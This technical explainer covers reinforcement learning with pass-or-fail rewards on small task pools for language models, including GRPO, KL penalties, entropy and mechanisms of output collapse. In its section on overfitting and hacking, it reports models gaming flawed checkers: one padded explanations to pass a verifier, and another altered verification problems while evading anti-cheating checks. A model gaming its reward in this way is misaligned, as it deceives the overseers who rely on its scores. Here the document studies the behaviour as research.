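# Policy drift and output narrowing in reinforcement learning on a small task pool, and how KL anchoring limits them

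## Reinforcement learning on a small set of tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and updating it to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, when the models can already write fluently and follow instructions, to make them better at mathematics, programming or using software tools. Some developers have hundreds of thousands of tasks for the model to practise on, but others have only a few hundred and reuse them many times during training.

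This kind of repetition can make the model's behaviour drift from the starting model's, even on subjects this training didn't cover, and can narrow its answers to a few variants. A common remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from a fixed copy of the starting model. Whether that penalty protects the model's general behaviour is an open question.

### From a score to an update

For any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). A language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called a *policy*, and one response drawn from it is a *rollout*. If the model acts as an agent, issuing commands and receiving their results over many steps, the rollout is the whole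 episode.

A deterministic program then checks the rollout and gives a fixed reward if the answer passes and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it runs the code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The quantity to raise is the average reward, J = Σ π(y|x) R(y), where the sum runs over all possible responses and R(y) is the reward. Nobody can compute that sum. But the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, which turns the gradient of J into an average over samples:

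∇J = average over rollouts y from π of [ R(y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

A handful of rollouts therefore gives an estimate of the expected gradient. The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to change the model's parameters to make response y more likely, and the reward sets the size of the step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, gives the full derivation. It also shows that subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the estimate less noisy and, if the baseline does not depend on the particular response, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*. The update raises the probability of a rollout if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

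The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of about the same size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of eight rollouts with three correct, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = 1.29, each wrong one gets −0.375/0.484 = −0.77, and every token gets the advantage of its rollout. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65. If all eight were correct, or none, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the reward part of the update. The full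 algorithm also uses clipping, which removes a token's gradient once the token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio since sampling.

The three correct rollouts might be three different solutions or the same solution three times. The advantages are the same in both cases, because the check covers only correctness.

### Measuring distance and variety

To measure how far a policy has moved, trainers keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one from just before reinforcement learning began. This copy is the *reference policy*. The usual measure of separation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

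KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the current policy's probability to the reference policy's, taken over responses from the current policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51. A true distance would be the same both ways, so Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of the same textbook, treats "KL distance" as a colloquial term.

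For real responses, the sum again has too many terms to compute exactly. Trainers instead estimate the KL divergence by sampling rollouts from the current policy and averaging the difference between each rollout's log probability under that policy and under the reference model. This estimate covers only the prompts used to generate the rollouts.

*Entropy* measures the spread of a single distribution:

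H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) ln π(y|x)

Two equally likely answers have an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, two with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.33, and a single certain answer has 0. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared average entropy per token with a more direct measure of variety, the proportion of distinct word sequences among a model's responses to competition problems. The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.88 over four training settings. This result comes from one mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, but it makes token entropy a reasonable stand-in for variety, and measuring it takes much less computation than comparing answers.

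Another way to detect variety is to see whether extra attempts help. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. If a single rollout succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown. Given n rollouts of which c are correct, the unbiased estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The group of eight with three correct has an estimated pass@2 of 1 − 10/28 = 0.64. (Putting p = 3/8 into the simpler formula gives 0.61, which is why the correction matters for small groups.)

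Pass@k with a large k detects rare successes. A problem that the policy solves one time in a hundred has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. If training makes the usual route to an answer more reliable but eliminates the rare routes, pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls.

### How small is a small pool?

The fixed set of prompts or environments used in training is the *task pool*, and one use of every task in it is a *pass*, or epoch. If each training step takes 64 prompts, with 8 rollouts for each, a run of 1,000 steps uses prompts 64,000 times and generates 512,000 rollouts, divided among however many tasks are in the pool.

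| Tasks in the pool | Steps per pass | Passes in 1,000 steps | Rollouts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 250 | 2,000 |
| 616 | 9.6 | 104 | 831 |
| 7,500 | 117 | 8.5 | 68 |
| 17,000 | 266 | 3.8 | 30 |

Published experiments cover this range and go well beyond it. Jin and colleagues trained the same model on pools from about 17,000 mathematics problems down to 616. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, made 20 passes over a standard set of 7,500 competition problems with 8 rollouts per problem each time, for a total of 160 rollouts per problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used the smallest possible pool. They copied a single problem to fill a batch of 128 and sampled 8 responses to each copy, so every step used 1,024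 rollouts of that problem. Improvement can also stop after very few passes. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that, in an agent run on 363 tasks, the second and third passes brought no improvement.

Experimenters sometimes choose a tiny task pool in order to study its effects. Otherwise, pools are usually small because tasks are expensive, especially for agents. A programming task for an agent needs a working copy of a software project. According to *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), its dependencies must install correctly, its tests must run reliably, and the tests must match the written description of the problem. Building such an environment is expensive even for one programming language, and the methods transfer poorly to other languages. *MEnvAgent* (2026) attributes the scarcity of checkable software tasks to the difficulty of building these environments.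 Running them also costs money. The GRPO baseline in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) had six text-game tasks and a budget of 448 samples.

In specialist domains, problems can be in short supply. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training on Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks mathematically that a program meets its specification. The run made about 13 passes over its prompts with 8 completions per prompt, so the model attempted each one a little over 100 times. Many other kinds of work can't be checked automatically, or nobody has written a check yet. *SETA* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a command-line terminal, points out that repository-level programming, by contrast, has supervision built into the changes developers propose on GitHub. It adds that benchmarks curated by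 people are insufficient for reinforcement learning at scale.

A laboratory with enough engineers can enlarge a small task pool by building more tasks, at least in software. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an automatic builder that produced over 100,000 environments and whose success rate rose from 16.5% to 57.2%. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports a collection of about 800,000 tasks. Whether a pool is small depends on how much training it has to support, and even a large pool can stop producing gains. *RLVE* (2025) started from a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems added 0.49 percentage points to its average score, while 1,100 GPU-hours on new environments of adjustable difficulty added 3.37.

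### The claim about the anchor

The penalty enters training through the objective. In the form given by *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is a number of the trainer's choosing. At β = 0 the starting model does not appear in the objective, which leaves the way open to *forgetting*, the loss of abilities outside the task pool. At any higher value the penalty ties the policy to the reference, hence the name *KL anchor*.

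*DeepSeekMath* set the KL coefficient β to 0.04, Wang and colleagues set it to 0.001, and Jin and colleagues removed the KL term. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the term. Omitting it avoids running a second model alongside the first. These recipes lose something only if a KL anchor computed on a small task pool preserves the model's general behaviour and still lets it learn the task. The claim that it does both needs four premises.

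1. Distance on the pool predicts loss elsewhere. The penalty is an average over rollouts from the trained tasks, and it is not obvious that it should carry any information about the rest of what the model does. The best reason to think so is a result of Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which Lambert summarises: the KL divergence on the new task's prompts correlated strongly with forgetting of earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). They took the average over the starting model's responses, however, and the penalty takes it over the current policy's. In the two-answer example that was the difference between 0.51 and 0.37.

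2. The penalty limits that distance. Strictly, β sets a price and no ceiling. If a change in behaviour lifts the reward from 0 to 1, then at β = 0.04 the objective favours the change up to a distance of 25 nats, and at β = 0.001 up to 1,000.

3. Limited distance keeps answers varied. Suppose that the reference policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that training eliminates the rarer one. The KL divergence is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. That is less than a third of the 0.37 in the earlier example, where both answers survived. So a small divergence is compatible with the complete loss of an alternative, and this premise needs evidence of its own.

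4. The policy can still learn the task. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, any policy that always solves it lies at least ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats away. At β = 0.2 the penalty for going there is 1.4, which is more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. At β = 0.04 it is 0.28, and the move pays. Hard tasks thus call for a low β, and a low β is also what permits large distances.

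## Drift, narrowing, overfitting and reward hacking

A KL anchor directly limits drift, which is the policy's distance from the reference policy. A long run on a small task pool can also lead to output narrowing, overfitting and reward hacking, and a trainer who watches only the reward curve can easily mistake one of these four problems for another.

- *Drift* is movement away from the reference policy. Its measure is KL(π ‖ π_ref) on a stated set of prompts. Without the prompts the number means little, since a policy can move a long way on the pool and hardly at all elsewhere.
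- *Narrowing* is the concentration of probability on fewer distinct responses. Its measure is a fall in the entropy of the policy's responses to a given prompt. What counts as distinct depends on the purpose, because two proofs that differ by a comma are different strings but the same proof.
- *Overfitting* is a rise in the score on the pool that does not carry over to held-out tasks of the same kind. Its measure is the growth of the gap between the two scores.
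- *Reward hacking* is a rise in the reward without a rise in the quality that the reward stands for. Detecting it takes a second, better measure of quality.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls reward hacking over-optimization and distinguishes it from overfitting, which appears when one measure gives different results on two sets of data. In over-optimization, two measures disagree because the one used in training was imperfect. Adding tasks may therefore fix overfitting, but it does not correct a faulty checker.

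### The four changes on a single prompt

Narrowing, overfitting and reward hacking cannot happen without drift, because a policy with the same probabilities as the reference policy also has the same entropy and scores. But they may require very little drift. Suppose the reference policy gives sixteen equally likely answers to a prompt, so its entropy is ln 16 = 2.77 nats.

| Change during training | KL from the reference (nats) | Entropy afterwards (nats) | Success rate |
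|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen answers are correct, and only one survives | 2.77 | 0 | 1 → 1 |
| All sixteen are correct, and the policy moves to sixteen other correct answers, each 1,000 times rarer under the reference | 6.91 | 2.77 | 1 → 1 |
| Eight of the sixteen pass the check, and their combined share rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.37 | 2.40 | 0.5 → 0.9 |

Collapsing to a single answer gives a KL divergence of ln 16 nats, because that answer's probability rises from 1/16 to 1. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.003 nats per token. Moving to sixteen rarer answers gives a KL divergence of ln 1,000 nats, two and a half times as large, but leaves as much variety as before, so ranking the two runs by KL divergence would misidentify which one had narrowed.

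In the last row every answer survives, and both the KL divergence and the loss of entropy are small. If the gain appears only on the task pool, the policy has overfit. If the eight answers pass because of a fault in the checker, the policy is reward hacking. If neither is true, the policy has simply improved. The KL divergence and the entropy on this prompt are the same in all three cases.

### Distribution collapse

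Researchers described narrowing before training on verifiable rewards became common. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley called its extreme form *distribution collapse*. They pointed out that a policy maximises average reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or responses if several tie, because any probability on the others lowers the average.

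They distinguished this collapse from poor exploration and from a wrong reward. Poor exploration means that training never samples the good responses, but a trainer that could sample every possible response uniformly would still be aiming at the same collapsed optimum. And even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that could write only the single best text. Earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation had already reported less fluent and less varied output after this kind of training.

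Korbak and colleagues argued that collapse is a problem even on the many tasks that have one best answer, because the spread of a model's answers also measures its uncertainty, and because methods that sample many answers and combine them often beat the single most likely one. An experiment by Jin and colleagues supports the concern about uncertainty. After GRPO training, their model gave higher probability to both its correct and incorrect responses, and the difference between the two shrank, so its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right.

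When the reward is pass or fail, the argument about the optimum explains only part of the narrowing. All correct responses get the same top score, so a policy that produces sixteen different correct answers gets the same reward as one that produces a single correct answer. Maximising the reward therefore explains why wrong answers disappear, but the loss of correct answers must come from the updates themselves.

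### Overfitting and hacking in real runs

The Dafny run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* shows how hard it can be to tell these changes apart. Reward on training problems kept improving while reward on held-out problems diverged from it, which the paper calls consistent with overfitting. But the reward reflected several behaviours, including writing valid syntax, meeting the specification, exploiting quirks of the prompts, and altering the verification problem without triggering the anti-cheating checks. The gap between training and held-out reward shows that some of the gain did not transfer, but it doesn't show which part.

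Jin and colleagues found a clearer case when they varied the number of updates per batch of rollouts. Going from one update to four raised the training reward, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 44.1% to 45.0%, and pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. Token entropy also fell, from 0.118 to 0.018 nats, so the four-update run both overfitted and narrowed.

Reward hacking is harder to establish, because a trainer who had a true measure of quality would normally train on it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting with both a true measure and a flawed one. Their model explains the decisions of access-control rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which ones matter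 to each decision. The true measure rewards an explanation for citing those features and no others. The flawed measure checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cites every feature always passes.

A model with 4 billion parameters trained on the flawed score for 150 steps. On 96 held-out cases, the flawed score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and one from late in training cited eight features when only three decided the outcome. This was not overfitting, because the padding generalised to the held-out cases, which came from rule sets the model had never trained on. Training on the true score with the same recipe raised that score to an average of 0.871.

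The true score was lower than that of a model trained on the exact reward in all ten replication runs, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The size of the loss did not replicate, and the experiments used small models and one training algorithm. They show that hacking can occur without overfitting, but they do not measure how often it does.

A high reward does not prove hacking either. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the allow-or-block verdict, the reward reached 1.000 almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The true score ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting value.

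When no exact score is available, a second imperfect one can still help detect overfitting to the first. In an experiment Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues split a set of human preference judgements in half, trained a separate scoring model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the scorers. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that scorer stopped carrying over to the other. This comparison can't reveal a fault that both scorers share.

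### What each instrument misses

The best evidence that token entropy tracks variety is still the rank correlation of 0.88 that Jin and colleagues found between entropy and *n-gram diversity*. This measure of variety is the product of the proportions of distinct word sequences of each length from one to five. They raised or lowered entropy by adding a small bonus or penalty for it. In a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.89.

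That result concerns wording, and final answers can behave differently. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses per mathematics problem from models before and after reinforcement learning. For ProRL, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. For DAPO-32B, token entropy likewise rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Part of the fall in answer entropy comes from improved accuracy, since ProRL's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% and correct responses to a problem share an answer. Still, token entropy alone would have suggested that these models had become more varied.

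One reason for the mismatch is that token entropy counts every choice of word equally. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split the vocabulary into scaffolding (connectives such as "thus" and "wait", plus formatting) and content (everything else). If the next token is scaffolding with probability s, the entropy divides exactly:

H = H(s) + s × H(scaffolding) + (1 − s) × H(content)

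where H(s) is the entropy of the choice between the two kinds. Suppose that at one point the model has an even chance of writing a connective, four connectives are equally likely, and the content is already settled. The entropy is 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 = 1.39 nats. At another point it must write one of four equally likely numbers, and the entropy is again 1.39. Only the second choice picks a number. In models trained on mathematics or distilled from stronger reasoners, scaffolding accounted for 26% to 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. So measured entropy can fall because a policy has settled on its favourite connectives. These are not always idle, though: "wait" can turn a solution around, and in one distilled model the connective carried at least some information about the content that followed.

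Averaging entropy over a batch hides differences between tasks. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that average entropy varies widely between prompts, and even between responses to the same prompt. If half the tasks in a pool have an entropy of 0.6 and the other half have collapsed to zero, the mean is 0.3, the same as if every task had an entropy of 0.3. A small pool makes it practical to record entropy for each task separately.

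Entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. Jin and colleagues compared it with average scores on seven benchmarks and found rank correlations from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to 0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. In the Llama model the correlation on IF-Eval was −0.83, so even its sign depends on the model. The model's entropy on the words of a problem was also nearly unrelated to its accuracy on that problem (average correlation 0.07). Accuracy kept rising when they added an adjustable bonus that held entropy near its starting value, so gains in accuracy evidently do not always require narrowing.

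Counting distinct word sequences is more direct, but the result depends on length. A longer text repeats more common words, so its score drops even if its ideas are just as varied. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) therefore also reports a version that divides the score by its expected value for random text of the same length. Both versions measure only wording, so neither can distinguish sixteen different proofs from sixteen paraphrases of one proof. The paper also converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning and measures how spread out the vectors are.

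Pass@k detects that a policy has lost ways of solving a problem only if the loss makes the policy fail. In the collapse from sixteen correct answers to one, pass@k is 1 before and after for every k. Which of two models scores higher can also depend on k. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt, against 4% for the model it started from. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. The total can also stay the same while the set of solved questions changes. In one comparison, both models solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same. At very large k, wrong solutions that the checker occasionally accepts can inflate pass@k.

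KL divergence on the pool's prompts measures any change in probability, however trivial. If the reference policy opens one response in a hundred with "Okay" and the trained policy always does, that habit alone adds ln 100 = 4.6 nats, more than narrowing from sixteen equally likely correct answers to one. The policy can also change by a different amount on prompts outside the pool. Jin and colleagues found that the model's entropy on prompt text fell more for competition mathematics, the kind of task it was training on, than for instruction-following prompts.

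KL divergence on other prompts comes closer to measuring what an anchor is meant to limit. But someone has to choose those prompts, and the size of the divergence doesn't show whether the policy has improved. A policy that has become better at chemistry can be as far from the reference as one that has become worse.

Held-out tests can show whether the policy is improving or worsening, and they expose overfitting. But if they use the training checker, they repeat its mistakes, such as rewarding padded explanations. A test that checks only the final answer also passes a response whose reasoning has become unreadable. Average scores can also stay steady while outputs narrow. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes, second-hand, a case of deployed agents whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the diversity of their output fell by a factor of 6.5. That case did not involve reinforcement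 learning.

Two runs by Jin and colleagues are better evidence. Token entropy on the trained tasks rose from 0.37 nats to 0.54 in one run and 0.88 in the other. The average score on IF-Eval, which was outside the task pool, rose from 22.7% to 31.4% and 33.7%. But pass@64 on the same IF-Eval prompts fell from 80.5% to 66.2% and 62.1%, so the model could no longer solve some prompts that it used to solve within 64 attempts.

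## Why repeated updates concentrate probability

Training with a pass-or-fail reward makes policies drop some correct answers, even though all correct answers earn the same reward. This happens because the gradient raises the probability of a correct answer the policy already gives frequently more than that of an equally good answer it gives rarely, and the difference adds up over many updates.

### The push on each answer

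A language model computes a number called a *logit*, z, for each option, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k)

To keep the algebra short, treat each complete answer as one option with its own logit. Raising z_i slightly raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. If answer k earns reward r_k, the mean reward is J = Σ p_k r_k, and adding up the effects gives

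∂J/∂z_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ p_k r_k = p_i (r_i − J)

With learning rate η, the expected change in an answer's logit is therefore η p_i (r_i − J). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same expression for single tokens, as learning rate times probability times advantage. The mean reward J appears even if the trainer subtracts no baseline because, as *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the softmax centres the rewards.

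Suppose a prompt has two correct answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. The mean reward is 0.8. At a learning rate of 1, the logits change by 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10, 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06 and 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16, and the new probabilities are 0.531, 0.306 and 0.164. Both correct answers become more probable, but the ratio of the likelier one to the other rises from 1.67 to 1.73, even though both earn the same reward.

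Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general rule that, under small exact gradient steps, log(p_i/p_j) changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j, where p is an answer's probability and a is its advantage, r − J. If answers i and j have equal rewards, the rate is (p_i − p_j) a, which is positive whenever answer i is likelier and the policy still makes some mistakes.

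### A brake that never reverses

As the error rate approaches 0, J approaches 1 and the advantage of a correct answer approaches 0, so the updates get smaller. Their direction never changes, though, and the ratio keeps growing. The table shows the same example over many small updates at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Wrong answer | Likelier correct answer | Rarer correct answer | Ratio of the correct answers | Updates needed | Updates needed if the advantage is divided by the standard deviation |
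|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 2.3 | 120 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 3.8 | 630 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 5,700 | 350 |

The ratio of the likelier correct answer's probability to the rarer one's has no upper limit. Call these answers A and B. Their logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, so dz_A/dz_B = exp(z_A − z_B), and integrating this shows that exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A) stays constant. Here the constant is 1/0.3 − 1/0.5 = 1.33, so z_B can never rise above ln 0.75. The wrong answer's probability can therefore approach zero only if z_A grows without bound, which makes the ratio exp(z_A − z_B) grow without bound too.

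The last column shows the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. For a pass-or-fail reward in a very large group, the standard deviation is √(J(1 − J)) for every answer to the prompt, so the policy passes through the same rows, but faster. At an error rate of 1%, a correct answer's advantage is 0.1 instead of 0.01. The effect is limited in small groups. In a group of eight, a nonzero standard deviation is at least 0.33, so the division multiplies an advantage by at most about 3.

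When every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives no update. At an error rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. Such groups pause the narrowing, but the reward does not restore answers that the policy has already stopped producing.

Sinha and colleagues' theorem does not establish their claims that the ratio grows exponentially and that the collapse does not depend on the optimization algorithm. With pass-or-fail rewards, growth slows as errors disappear. *Natural policy gradient* can prevent the divergence because it rescales the step so that the logit change is ηa, without the factor p. Both correct logits in the example would then rise by 0.2 at a learning rate of 1, and the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 1.67.

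Experiments by Sinha and colleagues do support the role of the factor p. In a grid world with two equally rewarded end points, 35 routes led to one and 7 to the other. Under GRPO, the policy reached both early in training, but eventually nearly all its samples went to the first, even with an entropy bonus. The researchers then divided each rollout's reward by the share of its group that reached the same outcome, which cancels p, and the two end points stayed about equally common. They also trained language models on puzzles with many valid answers. On a puzzle about cause and effect, the model could produce 16.0% of the valid answers after ordinary GRPO and 43.9% after the corrected version, averaged over five runs.

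### What a group of eight misses

The expected update averages over every sample the policy might draw, but each actual update uses only a small group. An answer with probability 0.05 is absent from eight independent rollouts with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. Its logit then gets no direct update, while the sampled correct answers become more likely. If its probability falls to 0.025, it is absent 82% of the time, so it has fewer chances to recover.

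Random sampling also breaks ties between correct answers. If two correct answers each have a probability of 0.4, the expected update keeps them equal. But if a sampled group happens to contain four copies of one and two of the other, the update makes the first more likely than the second, and from then on the expected update widens the gap.

A few hundred tokens into a response, a rollout may be the only one in its group to have reached a particular context, so the update there relies on one sample. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the update for this case. If the rollout has advantage A and its next token had probability p, that token's logit changes by ηA(1 − p), and the logit of every other token v changes by −ηA p_v. A correct rollout therefore lowers the logits of all other tokens at that point, including tokens that would also have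 led to a correct answer.

### The entropy law

These changes to single answers or tokens add up to a change in entropy. To first order,

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where the covariance is over options drawn from the current policy. Entropy falls if the options that were already likely receive the larger logit increases. Under natural policy gradient, Δz = ηA, which gives the usual form of the law:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, A)

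Ordinary policy gradient has Δz = ηpA, so pA replaces A in the covariance.

In the three-answer example, the formula predicts that the first step at a learning rate of 1 will lower entropy by 0.032 nats, and the actual fall is 0.035. The likelier correct answer contributes −0.017, the wrong answer −0.019, and the rarer correct answer +0.003. According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding a token lowers entropy if its probability is above exp(−H), which is 0.36 here, and raises entropy if its probability is below that value. More than half of the net fall comes from suppressing the wrong answer, which is an intended effect of training.

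The law assumes small steps and samples from the current policy. The advantage form also assumes that the logit for each option in each context can change independently. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) states this last condition as a requirement that a step on the sampled token not substantially affect the other tokens' logits. Real models violate it because one set of weights produces all the logits. Their optimizers also rescale the gradient in ways the derivation leaves out.

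Tests of the law disagree unless we consider its two parts separately. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that the covariance and the change in entropy "matched exactly", and that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. Jin and colleagues recorded both versions of the covariance in five training settings and found only weak correlations with the change in entropy. They suspect the cause is AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

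Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, avoided the optimizer problem by measuring how the logits changed between successive checkpoints. The formula then predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases and explained 94% of the variance in its size. This supports the step from logits to entropy, at least in the one model family they tested. The step from advantages to logits remains doubtful, and a trainer would need it to predict narrowing from the rewards.

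### Which tokens lower the entropy

Jin and colleagues separated the updates by the sign of the advantage. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with non-positive advantages. Ordinary GRPO, with the same four updates per batch, ended at 0.018. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two restricted runs ended at 0.028 and 2.18, respectively. Jin and colleagues conclude that positive-advantage tokens are the main driver of entropy collapse.

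Their explanation is that the policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so rewarding its samples makes those tokens likelier, while penalising its samples spreads the probability out. However, the size of each sample's effect matters as well as its frequency. Suppose a context has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the advantage is 1 whichever is sampled. By the formula of Zhang and colleagues, sampling the likely token changes entropy by −0.04η and sampling the rare one changes it by +0.36η. Weighted by how often each token is sampled, the two effects cancel exactly.

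More generally, the sign alone cannot explain the contrast. Training only on correct rollouts uses rewards of 1 and 0, and training only on wrong ones uses rewards of 0 and −1. These rewards differ by a constant, which the softmax removes, so the expected update for any one prompt points in the same direction in both cases. The large difference that Jin and colleagues measured must come from something the expected update leaves out.

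Small samples are one possible cause. Eight rollouts miss a token of probability 0.1 in 43% of cases, so the distribution may narrow slightly many times before a large expansion offsets the narrowing. Under negative advantages, small expansions are frequent and large contractions are rare. The optimizer, the older samples in each batch, and clipping may also contribute. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that clipping shifts entropy even when the rewards are random.

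In another comparison, Jin and colleagues found that final entropy depends on which tokens receive updates. *Clip-Cov*, a method from Cui and colleagues, removes the gradient from a small set of tokens with high covariance between log probability and advantage. It raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.209, while removing the gradient from the same proportion of randomly chosen positive-advantage tokens raised it only to 0.058. Covariance therefore helps identify tokens with a large effect on entropy, even though it predicted the overall change in entropy poorly. Average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was about 45% in all three runs.

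Zhang and colleagues trained separately on updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it, a distinction they call *polarity*. The policy kept its variety but learned less when trained only on entropy-raising updates. Training only on entropy-lowering updates improved reward early, but entropy fell quickly and later exploration suffered. The strongest entropy-raising updates were often on words such as "and", "that" and "first", while the strongest entropy-lowering ones were often on words such as "find", "product" and "final". When a method preserves entropy, some of it may therefore be variation in words that connect or order the text.

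In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added up the estimated effects of all the tokens in each batch on entropy. The entropy-lowering updates outweighed the entropy-raising ones, most strongly in the first 50 steps, when entropy fell sharply from about 0.25 nats. It eventually fell almost to zero. The same happened with one update per batch as with eight, so collapse does not require old samples. Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch used the same starting model and training problems but ended with much higher entropy, at 0.118. Its peak learning rate was about a third of what Xu and colleagues used for single updates, and its batches were 16 times larger. Either difference could explain the gap.

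### Is entropy the price of reward?

Cui and colleagues fitted a curve to the entropy H and benchmark performance R of their runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b

with constants a and b for each setup. Performance peaks at b − a, when entropy reaches zero. On this curve, a policy that goes from 0.5 nats to 0.1 has already made 84% of the gain available to it. A June 2025 summary published under the paper's title says that the experiments covered eleven models from four families, with no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain.

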